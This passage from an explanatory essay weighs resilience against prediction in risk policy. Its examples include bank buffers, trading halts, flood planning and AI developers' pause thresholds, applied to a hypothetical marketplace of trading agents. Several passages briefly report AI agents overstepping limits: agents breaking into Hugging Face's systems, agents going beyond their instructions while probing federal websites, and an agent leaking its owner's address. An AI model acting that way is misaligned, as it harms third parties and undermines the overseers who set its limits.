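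Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* gave a rule for striking the balance. Short (1990) summarises it in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* as saying that resilience is the better strategy unless people can both predict a change and know what to do about it. The second condition is easy to overlook, but even a perfect forecast of a cascade would not help the marketplace operator prevent it if the staff did not know which trades to stop.

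Wildavsky also argued that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Short objected that this ignores fairness, because the people harmed by a failure may not be the ones who benefit from its lessons. For example, if a cascade costs shoppers $5 million, it matters whether a million of them lose $5 each or 2,000 households each lose $2,500 of rent money.

### How the measures work without a forecast

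A reserve fund can repay shoppers whether a software bug, a fraud or a power cut caused their losses. Spare capacity like this works because it responds to the damage instead of the cause. It fails when the damage exceeds the reserve, so someone still has to decide how large it should be.

Dividing a system into compartments limits how far damage can spread. Holling describes an experiment in which predatory mites and the mites they ate lived in a small enclosure. When both could move freely, their numbers swung more and more widely. After the experimenters added barriers, both species survived, because mites from other parts of the enclosure could repopulate any part where they had died out.

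The operator could similarly divide its market into ten sections that do not trade with one another. In the earlier table of payoffs, a cascade costs the operator $10 million compared with an ordinary year, so a 5% chance of one costs $500,000 a year on average. If every cascade stays in the section where it starts, the average cost falls to $50,000. But if one cascade in five comes from a flaw that all the agents share and hits all ten sections at once, the average cost is $140,000. Dividing the market is then worthwhile if it costs less than $360,000 a year in lost trade.

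Diversity helps with the shared flaw. Holling's 1996 chapter describes African grasslands where wild herds grazed heavily and then moved on. This kept a mix of productive grasses and deep-rooted ones that could survive drought. When ranchers replaced the herds with cattle that grazed moderately all year, the productive grasses took over. The land yielded more at first, but a drought could then turn it into scrub. Diversity usually lowers output in good years because some of the variety is less productive.

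Reversibility lets an operator undo an error without having foreseen it. Making trades reversible for a day would cover many kinds of mistake, but reversing a trade doesn't undo all its effects. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that shares its owner's address while trying to book a restaurant. If the booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, the first one still has the address.

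Speed matters most when damage causes more damage. If losses double every ten minutes, a team that stops a cascade after half an hour instead of an hour reduces the loss to an eighth. Fast detection therefore leaves less for every other measure to do, so the reserve can be smaller and fewer trades need reversing.

### Bank buffers and the pandemic

The largest test of spare capacity comes from banking. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, required banks to hold more and better capital. Its Basel III rules require a bank to hold top-quality capital worth at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. The bank may use the buffer in bad times if it accepts limits on dividends and bonuses.

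Covid-19 then caused a severe recession that did not start in the banks. *Basel Committee's reforms helped cushion the impact of Covid-19 shock on banks* (2021) concluded that the extra capital and liquidity helped banks absorb the shock and that the system would have faced more stress without them. This is encouraging evidence that a buffer can protect against a shock its designers did not have in mind. But the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was judging its own rules, and government support for households and firms also kept many loans from going bad. We cannot observe how banks would have fared with that support but without the extra capital.

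Maxwell (2021) reported in *Post-crisis bank reforms ensured muted Covid impact, Basel Committee says* that banks were also reluctant to use their buffers. The committee suggested that they feared the limits on payouts and the stigma of looking weak. This reluctance can defeat the buffers' purpose, because a buffer that banks won't use is in effect a higher minimum. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of risk-weighted loans and $70 million of capital, a ratio of 7%, and then loses $20 million. Its remaining $50 million is still above the minimum, so it could keep lending. If it insists on getting back to 7% and can't raise new capital, it has to shrink its loans to about $714 million. If every bank does the same, firms lose credit in the middle of a recession.

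### The bank failures of 2023

Three years later, customer withdrawals tested the banking system again. According to the Financial Stability Institute's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), four banks with combined assets of more than $1 trillion closed, went into receivership or needed rescue. The failures led to large-scale public support, which the reforms were supposed to make unnecessary.

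Capital was a poor defence against such rapid withdrawals. Credit Suisse had reported a capital ratio of about 14% at the end of 2022, roughly twice the 7% in the example. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day. That bank had put much of its money into long-term government-backed bonds, which carried almost no risk of default but lost value when interest rates rose.

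Regulators had also prepared for bank failures through "resolution", in which the authorities close or restructure a bank over a weekend and make its investors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses. When Credit Suisse failed, Switzerland instead used public money to back a takeover by its rival UBS. The Swiss finance minister did not want the country to be the first to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

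The Financial Stability Board still judged the framework sound, partly because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative, Investment Executive reported. That is a generous test, because a plan that officials are afraid to use does little to convince investors that they will bear the losses next time. The board also concluded that resolution needs a temporary public source of cash, so even an orderly closure may depend on the state.

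The three American failures raised a different problem, because regulators had still needed to predict which banks would matter, and they predicted wrongly. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) found that banks outside the official list of globally important ones could still endanger the system when they failed. The board then said that regulators should consider extending planning and loss-absorbing requirements to more banks.

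### When traders see a halt coming

Trading halts are a faster kind of protection, meant to give people time to think and buyers time to arrive. The pause in the 2010 flash crash lasted only five seconds. American stock exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, stop it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. In March 2020, the index triggered the first halt on four days. It never fell 13% in a day that month, but it might not have fallen that far without the halts either.

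Trading halts can also contribute to the price falls they are meant to stop. A trader who expects the market to close may sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price closer to the threshold for a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, shows in a theoretical model that this "magnet effect" can make a halt more likely as prices approach the threshold.

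China's experience fits the theory. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in share prices stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Prices reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Both times, prices fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule on 8 January. Prices might have fallen anyway, so two days are weak evidence of a magnet effect, but the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which gave sellers an obvious reason to hurry.

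At a 5% chance of a cascade, the automatic halt was worth $660,000 in an average year, compared with $500,000 for uncapped trading. Agents may rush to trade before the halt, making a cascade more likely, but the halt keeps its advantage unless that chance rises to about 10.7%, more than double. The marketplace operator could test whether this happens by telling agents the halt's threshold in some simulated markets but not in others.

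### Closed seas and unfinished experiments

A marine reserve, an area closed to fishing, protects some fish from errors in the stock estimate. If a quarter of the Canadian cod had stayed inside a reserve, that quarter would have been spared even if the quota had mistakenly been set at 40% of the stock. But to fill that quota, boats would have had to catch 53% of the cod outside the reserve. A reserve would also have given much less protection to fish that regularly swam across its boundary.

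Marine reserves seem to help the life inside them. Sarah Lester and colleagues pooled studies of 124 reserves in *Biological effects within no-take marine reserves* (2009) and found that the total weight of living things rose by 446% on average. Part of the difference may be because some reserves were placed where life was already abundant, or because fishing boats moved and depleted the waters used for comparison. The figure is also weak evidence about whether a reserve can save a whole fishery.

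Adaptive management is meant to build resilience through learning. Managers treat a policy as an experiment, monitor the results and revise it in response. This suits systems that nobody can predict, but managers often fail to carry it out. In 1997 the ecologist Carl Walters, who helped to develop the method, reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments, and only two of those had a sound statistical design. The obstacles included the cost and ecological risk of experiments, and officials who protected their own interests.

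A plan to adapt is therefore much weaker evidence of resilience than a reserve fund that already holds money. The marketplace operator could reduce this problem by agreeing on the budget, the measurements and the person in charge before the experiment starts.

### The case for resilience in AI policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject numerical estimates of AI's largest risks, are prominent advocates of resilience. They and other critics argue that rules focused on AI models obstruct useful applications and do little to prevent harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many of these criticisms compelling and adds that harm comes from whole systems. Nearly 1,400 people died in Hurricane Katrina, for example, because of weak public services and crumbling infrastructure as well as a broken levee, yet officials responded with a $14.5 billion flood barrier. The essay recommends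 that policymakers start from the harm and look for every point at which someone could reduce it.

Jamie Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* explains three groups of measures, a classification developed with colleagues. If criminals use AI to write convincing scam emails, a government can deter them with visibly enforced laws (avoidance), email companies can improve their spam filters (defence), and insurers can repay the victims (remedy). None of these measures requires knowing which AI model the criminals used. That is useful because models are getting cheaper to build, users can remove safeguards, and the same abilities often help both attackers and defenders.

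Bernardi uses the car as an example. Road deaths in the twentieth century rose with the number of cars, then fell from around 1970 as seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving took effect. The example shows that societies can adapt to a dangerous technology but may take decades to do so. Bernardi acknowledges that AI's speed and reach make adaptation harder.

Temporarily restricting access to a model can give people time to adapt. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability and let selected organisations use it to secure their own software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards. Such a delay helps defenders only if they can find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar models.

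Jenkins and colleagues conclude that the tools discussed for containing failures among AI agents are not mature enough to use with confidence. Their paper came out of a March 2026 workshop in Valencia, where 30 experts discussed isolating agents, "smart firewalls" that control what agents send and receive, and monitors that would work like antivirus software. Jenkins and colleagues also warn that an agent that changes its behaviour after a mistake may acquire a new weakness. An operator that chooses resilience today would therefore have to rely mostly on older methods, such as reserves and limits on what each agent can spend.

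### Losses that nobody can recover from

Only prevention helps with an irreversible loss, because afterwards nobody is left to recover or nothing is left to restore. For example, a civilisation that faces a 1% chance of extinction every year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. Halving the yearly risk raises that to 61%.

Wildavsky and Weiner recognised this limit in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), writing that where a slight error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Short thought that Wildavsky's later work gave the problem too little weight, because damage to the natural world might be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. People can find such a threshold by trial and error only by crossing it.

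In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) argues that people nearly always know something about a threat, and that even a little information lets them use either a risk approach or a resilience approach. Baum therefore questions the common view that resilience is the natural choice for threats people can't quantify. For example, Venice quarantined ships during the plague without knowing what bacteria were, and the quarantine lowered the chance of infection and helped the city keep working.

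Baum's hardest cases are a superintelligent AI and a hostile extraterrestrial civilisation. If either were vastly more powerful than humanity, little could make humanity resilient to it, so reducing the chance of meeting it might be more effective. This argument applies to an AI that could defeat every human defence, but not to a rush of trading agents that an operator can switch off. Disagreements about resilience in AI policy are often about which of these cases people face.

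### Protection that creates new risks

A safety net can encourage people to take more risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. IRGC's *Resource guide on resilience* (2018) lists it among the possible drawbacks of resilience. Suppose that reserves and reversible trades cut the cost of a cascade from $10 million to $4 million. If owners then let their agents trade more boldly and the annual chance of a cascade rises from 5% to 12.5%, the average cost is $500,000 a year, the same as before. The operator can limit this by making owners bear part of any loss their agents cause, although that makes the protection less complete.

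Success against one shock can also make a system more vulnerable to a larger one. Canadian foresters sprayed insecticide against the budworm in the 1950s and 1960s, and the trees survived. This encouraged the paper industry to build more mills. Meanwhile, the area of similar, only partly protected forest grew. According to Holling, a lapse in spraying could then have caused a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. On the west coast, hatcheries made salmon catches larger and steadier, which attracted more fishing. Many wild stocks died out, and the industry came to depend on a few artificial ones.

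Holling thought this loss was inevitable in any part of a system that people hold steady, and he found a similar pattern in animals' bodies. Land animals whose temperature varies with the weather can survive body temperatures across a range of about 40°C, while birds and mammals, which regulate theirs, can survive a range of only about 20°C. Yet birds and mammals have flourished, so steadiness can evidently be worth the loss, provided the regulation does not fail.

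On the marketplace, the equivalent would be staff who correct every small price swing. Owners might then stop checking their agents' trades, and developers would have no small failures to learn from. The operator could occasionally stop these corrections in a small section of the market, with strict spending limits, to see whether the agents still cope.

### When resilience is the better buy

Resilience is most attractive when the operator can cap the harm. If agents can trade only with money in their marketplace accounts, and those accounts hold $3 million in total, they can't lose more than $3 million in a cascade, whatever its cause. That limit no longer holds if agents can also borrow, draw on their owners' bank accounts or reveal personal data. An operator that can't prevent these actions should spend more of its money on prevention.

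Recovery also has to finish before the next shock. If cascades occur at random and T is the average time between them, the chance that another arrives during a recovery of length r is 1 − e^(−r/T). The table applies this formula to the two rates from the earlier dispute about the agents' behaviour.

| Time needed to recover | A cascade every 20 years | A cascade every two and a half years |
|---|---|---|
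| One month | 0.4% | 3% |
| Six months | 2.5% | 18% |
| Two years | 10% | 55% |

If the operator can recover in one month, it is fairly safe whichever rate is right and can leave the dispute unsettled, but if recovery takes two years, it needs to know the rate. Real shocks may also cluster, as crises often do, which would make a slow recovery more dangerous than it appears in the table.

The last condition is that the protection works against many causes of loss. Suppose that for the same money the operator can buy either a better price filter, which prevents 80% of the losses from pricing errors, or a faster recovery system, which reduces losses from every cause by 20%. The filter is the better purchase if pricing errors account for more than a quarter of all losses. Otherwise, the recovery system is. The operator can choose between them with only a rough idea of where its losses come from,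 without knowing how often cascades will happen.

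## Rules for switching from prediction to resilience

An operator who can afford protection must still decide when to stop waiting for a better forecast and start building. Waiting too long leaves the market exposed, and building too early wastes money on protection against a risk that a model could have measured. Several researchers have sorted risks by how much people know about them and matched a kind of policy to each class. Flood managers, water and bank regulators, and AI companies have gone further by writing down the conditions that trigger a change of policy.

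### Matching policy to the state of knowledge

The best-known scheme is a matrix by the science policy researcher Andy Stirling. *Keep it complex* (Stirling, 2010) argues that advisers too often treat every gap in knowledge as a measurable risk. The matrix distinguishes a lack of sound probabilities from a lack of agreement about which options, harms and benefits are at stake.

| Probabilities | Outcomes | Name | Suitable response |
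|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Agreed | Risk | Ordinary risk assessment |
| Unsound | Agreed | Uncertainty | Treat optimistic and pessimistic cases separately |
| Sound | Disputed | Ambiguity | Show how each side's assumptions change the ranking of options |
| Unsound | Disputed | Ignorance | Prefer reversible, flexible and varied policies |

Stirling accepts that ordinary risk assessment can still suit airline safety, familiar diseases and consumer products in normal use. The main evidence against using it everywhere is a set of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny error ranges or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude. Together, they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A government could discover this disagreement only by collecting the studies. Stirling doesn't say how large a spread in results should move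 a decision from one row of the matrix to another.

Klinke and Renn (1999) sorted risks into six types, named after figures from Greek myth, by checking whether each risk reached an extreme on some criterion. According to *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks?*, a summary of their scheme, ordinary risk-based rules suit "Damocles" risks, whose probabilities are well known. Precaution suits "Pythia" and "Pandora" risks, where both the probability and the damage are highly uncertain. The summary puts "Cyclops" risks, whose probabilities are poorly defined, in the risk-based group but then calls precaution more appropriate for them. The trading cap looks like a Cyclops problem, so the scheme would give the operator little help with it.

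Later versions of the scheme give resilience a more definite place. Renn (2013) lists four ways to manage a risk, from standard assessment to public debate. One of them, for uncertain risks, is to negotiate a level of safety and rely on containment and resilience. *Inclusive Resilience* (Renn 2016) links this approach to the capacity to cope. Renn and Stirling describe a screening step, in which a regulator checks each threat for seriousness or uncertainty before choosing how to appraise it. The operator needs such a step, but someone must still decide how much uncertainty is enough to switch from prediction to resilience.

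The policy analyst Warren Walker and colleagues use levels instead. At Level 1 the future is clear enough to plan for. At Level 2 analysts can give probabilities to several possible futures, and at Level 3 they can list a few futures but not say how likely each is. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, with many plausible futures or none that anyone can describe. An operator whose engineers hold two rival theories seems to be at Level 3. If the agents keep inventing new behaviour, the operator may be at Level 4, but the scheme doesn't include a way to measure when an operator has reached that level.

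All these schemes offer sensible responses and are useful for arguing about which kind of problem someone faces, but they leave the classification to judgement. A company that dislikes a rule can call the risk measurable while a campaigner calls it deeply uncertain, and neither has to support the claim with a number.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Flood planners use adaptive pathways, which are sequences of measures mapped out in advance, with later steps left open until they are needed. The planners watch certain quantities, called signposts, and start the next step when a signpost reaches a preset value, called a trigger.

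The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, is the standard example. Its planners expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres this century but could not rule out 2.7 metres. Building for the worst case at once would have been very expensive, and building only for the likely one could have left London with defences that nobody could extend in time. They planned steps that suit either future: maintain the existing walls and barrier, then raise the walls, then improve or replace the barrier.

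The date of each step depends on how long it takes to build:

trigger level = level at which the current defence fails − (rate of rise × time needed to build)

Suppose a barrier stops being adequate once the sea has risen 90 centimetres, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, the agency must commit to the replacement when the rise reaches 60 centimetres. If the rate is two centimetres a year, it must commit at 30 centimetres. The agency needs a usable forecast of the next 30 years, but it doesn't need to know the sea level in 2100. Sea level changes slowly enough to make such a forecast possible.

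The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls and how often the Thames Barrier closes. It recommends changes, but ministers control most of the money. The barrier's engineers want to keep closures below about 50 a year to leave time for maintenance. The barrier closed 50 times in the very wet winter of 2013–14. It has closed far less often in most years since, so a rule that started its replacement after one bad season would have given a false alarm.

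After the plan's first full review, the agency announced in 2023 that the walls upstream of the barrier would have to be raised by 2050, 15 years sooner than first planned. It now expects to decide the barrier's long-term future by about 2040. Monitoring has therefore moved one deadline, but the conditions for the most expensive step have not yet been met, so nobody knows whether a government will pay for it when they are.

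### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

Planners can choose the signposts with robust decision making, which tests a plan in thousands of plausible futures. Analysts search the results for the few conditions that best distinguish the futures in which the plan fails, and look for changes that would help in those conditions. Planners can then monitor those conditions without estimating how likely they are.

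RAND researchers did this for the Colorado River in a federal study completed in 2012. They found that supplies to the lower basin were in danger mainly when the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. Water managers can track both figures.

The river also has a trigger for automatic cuts. Under rules that the Interior Department adopted in 2007, deliveries fall when an August forecast puts Lake Mead below 1,075 feet at the start of the next year. This first happened in August 2021, and Arizona lost about 18% of its yearly allotment in 2022. The trigger worked as written, probably because the forecast had to be right only a few months ahead and the states had agreed on the cuts long before. But the cuts were too small, and by June 2022 federal officials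 were asking for reductions several times as large.

### A guide that regulators may ignore

The countercyclical capital buffer is a bank rule from the Basel III reforms. A national authority raises the capital that banks must hold when lending grows dangerously fast, and lowers it when the banks need to absorb losses. The usual guide is the credit gap, which is private debt as a percentage of national income, minus its long-run trend. The buffer starts when the gap passes 2 percentage points and reaches its normal maximum at 10:

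buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If debt is 160% of national income and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 points, and the guide's suggested buffer is 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. Banks normally have a year to comply with an increase, but the authority can cut the buffer at once.

Authorities can and do overrule the guide. Britain's credit gap was well below zero in the late 2010s, so the formula gave a buffer of zero, but the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the buffer to 1% by late 2018 and announced a further rise to 2%. On 11 March 2020 it cut the buffer to zero because of the pandemic. American regulators have had the same power throughout and have never raised their buffer above zero.

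Britain had capital to release in 2020 only because the committee had ignored the formula, which is a good argument for discretion. But the American record counts against discretion, because a regulator who is never required to act may never do so. The formula is also a poor guide to when to release the buffer, because national income falls faster than debt in a recession, so the gap can widen just as banks most need relief.

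### AI developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for model capabilities. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

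In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra was Critical. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

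OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Its reasons were the evidence about Astra and an incident in July in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only the evidence about Astra concerned a threshold OpenAI had set in advance.

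The held run restarted on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, which it had not yet proved when the August trigger fired. The model had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws, and Astra found two previously unknown ones in the process.

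The September pause was less like a trigger. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company paused within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. In those incidents, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Condon mentions no measurement that had passed a published limit. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had more safeguards, and it expected to pause again.

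Voluntary triggers depend on the company's willingness to keep them. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes that Anthropic made a similar pledge to pause but withdrew it in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals raced ahead. OpenAI has since proposed that companies share a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass the first check, which is on how well people can monitor a model.

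Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some of the limits written into law. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace overall. Amodei still rejects a general pause. He writes in the essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he names no signpost for that decision.

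The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Outsiders could check the date such a wait starts, and it doesn't require an estimate of the risk. Its value depends on what people can learn during the wait. If a safety test takes 45 days, a 14-day wait ends a month before the results arrive.

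Critics disagree about whether these proposals give the decision to the right people. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) objects that the AI industry should not regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate, but supports Amodei's view that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed. The problem the marketplace operator faces is how agents from many developers behave together, which none of these thresholds measures because they all concern a single developer's models.

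### A rule built from six signals

The evidence on risk models suggests six signals that an operator could monitor. The rule below combines that evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It applies to one decision and one protective measure at a time.

The operator starts with the measure's break-even point and the range of estimates from every model it accepts. It then widens the range if it sees any of three signs that the models are worse than they look:

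- **Models of the parts fail on new populations.** If forecasts built from tests of single agents miss the results of simulated markets that the modellers had not used, the operator adds the size of the miss.
- **The system changes faster than anyone can re-estimate the models.** The operator adds the largest change it has seen from one estimate to the next.
- **Incidents stay unexplained.** The operator raises the chance that the model is unsound and recalculates the estimate.

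If the whole range then falls on one side of the break-even point, no plausible model output would change the choice. The operator should take the better option and stop buying forecasts for that decision. The better option may be to build protection or not to build it, so this result is a reason to stop modelling but not, by itself, a reason to build.

If the range includes the break-even point, accepted models support different decisions, and the operator should ask whether an affordable test could settle the choice in time. The last signal is a forecast horizon shorter than the time the protection takes to build. In that case, a warning would come too late, so the operator has to decide now, using the range it has. A reasonable method is to pick the option with the smallest possible regret, provided that people can recover from the worst case.

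### The rule in the marketplace

Suppose the operator is considering a package of reserves, separate market sections and reversible trades. The package would take 18 months to build, and building and running it would cost $200,000 a year in total. As before, it would cut the cost of a cascade from $10 million to $4 million, so it is worth having if the chance of a cascade is above 3.3% a year. The operator can't rely on the automatic halt, because it has failed its tests.

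The operator can estimate the yearly chance of a cascade well enough for about six months ahead. After that, the developers will have replaced the agents' software.

| Signal | What the operator finds | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Models of the parts fail on new populations | Forecasts miss by 1.5 percentage points | Yes |
| The system changes faster than re-estimation | New agents every six months, but a full study takes a year | Yes |
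| Incidents stay unexplained | 3 of the last 20 | No |
| No plausible output changes the choice | Estimates of 2% and 8%, with a break-even point of 3.3% | No |
| Accepted models disagree across the break-even point | 2% is below it and 8% above | Yes |
| Horizon shorter than building time | 6 months against 18 | Yes |

The four signals present should not be treated as independent or equally important. The short horizon and the slow re-estimation both come from the turnover of agents. The misses on new populations matter because they could raise the 2% estimate to 3.5%, just past the break-even point, so the model with the lower figure could not settle the decision even if everyone trusted it. The unexplained incidents matter much less. In the earlier calculation, three unexplained incidents out of 20 gave a 4% chance that the model was unsound, which would raise the 2% estimate to only about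 2.7%.

If the operator builds the package and the true chance is 2%, it wastes $80,000 a year. If it doesn't build and the true chance is 8%, it forgoes $280,000 a year. Building has the smaller possible regret, so the operator should start now.

Waiting for a clearer forecast would be a mistake even if the forecast was right. Suppose the operator learns six months ahead that the danger will rise to 8%, and begins building that day. The market would still be unprotected for 12 months, at an expected extra loss of $480,000.

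The same forecast is still useful for the trading cap, because it looks six months ahead and the operator can impose a cap in a day. If at any point in the next 18 months both models put the chance of a cascade above 6.7%, the operator should cap trading until the package is ready. It would then be governing by both prediction and resilience, using the forecast to decide when to cap trading while preparing the package regardless of the forecast.

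### False alarms and gaming

A rule with several signs will often be triggered by chance. Suppose that each of the three signs of a bad model appears falsely in 10% of yearly reviews, independently of the others. Even if the model is sound, at least one sign will appear in 27% of years, and the chance of seeing one within five years is nearly 80%. This is one reason to let a sign widen the range and then compare the range with the break-even point, so that a false sign changes the policy only if the decision was already close.

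The operator could also wait until the same sign appears in two consecutive reviews, which would cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 3%. But waiting for the second review takes another year. That delay is acceptable for closing the market to agents, because closing it would do lasting damage to the business, but it is hard to justify for a reserve fund.

Many more false alarms are acceptable when a measure is quick to reverse. If OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, its staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI admits that similar checks on released models will sometimes stop legitimate work. An interrupted task can usually resume the same day, so acting on an alarm may be worthwhile even if the monitor is fairly unreliable.

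Gaming is harder to fix. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* warns that interested parties have strong incentives to choose the assumptions that give the number they want. Under the combined rule, they could also choose the models. A seller who opposes the package can't remove the 8% estimate by submitting a more optimistic model, but could argue that the model behind that estimate isn't acceptable. A supplier of reserve software could submit a pessimistic model to widen the range. The operator should therefore set the list of models, the break-even point and the definition of an explained incident before anyone sees the results. Someone outside the trading team should then apply them.

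Outsiders need to be able to check that a trigger fired for the stated reason. *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the August pause, quotes doubts that anyone outside OpenAI could verify its new safeguards. One commenter suspected that companies might start using safety pauses to explain away disappointing training runs. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a company would be easier to believe if it published the measurement that triggered the pause.

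### Switching back

A quiet year after the switch is weak evidence that the operator no longer needs protection. Reserves and reversible trades may have stopped small losses from becoming large ones, and cascades were rare to begin with. The operator should keep its models running and switch back only if the signals that prompted the switch have disappeared, so it has to keep paying some modellers after it stops relying on their models.

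The threshold for removing protection should also be lower than the threshold for building it. Suppose $90,000 of the package's $200,000 yearly cost is for running it and the rest pays for construction. Shutting down the package once it exists saves only the running cost, so keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of a cascade is above 1.5%, compared with 3.3% for building it. Both of the original estimates, 2% and 8%, are above 1.5%, so the operator can decide to keep the package without resolving the dispute between them. The gap between the thresholds also prevents the operator from repeatedly starting and stopping as its estimate moves around 3%.

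Fast measures also need a written condition for ending them. Otherwise a temporary cap may last for years because nobody wants the blame for lifting it, or end as soon as the sellers complain. A suitable condition would be that both models' monthly estimates of the chance of a cascade are below 6.7% twice in a row.

### Who has to prove what

If nobody can establish how large a risk is, whoever has to prove their case will lose. Suppose sellers had to show that the chance of a cascade is below 6.7% before trading without a cap. With estimates of 2% and 8%, they would fail, and the cap would stay. If a regulator instead had to show from the same evidence that the chance is above 6.7% before imposing a cap, the regulator would fail, and the sellers would trade without one.

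High-risk industries often put the burden on the developer by requiring a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and unexpected complexity at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Requiring a safety case could therefore stop development altogether if the standard is strict, or add little more than paperwork if it is loose.

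The cost of each mistake is a better guide to who should bear the burden of proof than a general principle. On a range of 2% to 8%, a needless cap could cost $420,000 a year, while wrongly leaving trading uncapped could cost $120,000, so the burden should be on whoever wants the cap. Adopting the package of reserves needlessly could cost $80,000, while wrongly rejecting it could cost $280,000, so the burden should be on whoever opposes it. These figures include only the operator's money. A regulator who included shoppers' losses might put the burden on opponents of the cap as well.

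### An excuse for doing nothing, or for doing anything

Calling a risk unassessable can be convenient. A company can argue that the government has no basis for a rule because nobody knows whether the company's agents are dangerous, while a government can argue that it may ban whatever it likes because nobody knows whether they are safe. Neither conclusion follows. A lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is no harm, as Stirling reminds experts, and it is not evidence of harm either.

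The combined rule makes it harder to use complexity as an excuse for inaction or for a ban, because it requires a specific claim. Anyone who declares a risk unassessable has to name the decision, the break-even point, the models that disagree and how long the protection takes to build. They also have to say which result would change their mind, and accept an expiry date for the declaration. An operator that wants to do nothing still has to show that doing nothing has the smaller regret. A regulator that wants to ban the agents has to compare the ban with cheaper measures, such as reserves or a cap.

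A determined operator or regulator could still choose inputs that produce the result it wants. Someone has to decide how to value a shopper's loss and which models are credible, and people with opposite interests will disagree about both. The rule at least makes them express that disagreement in figures that the other side can see and challenge, which is more useful to shoppers, sellers and courts than a statement that the system is too complex.
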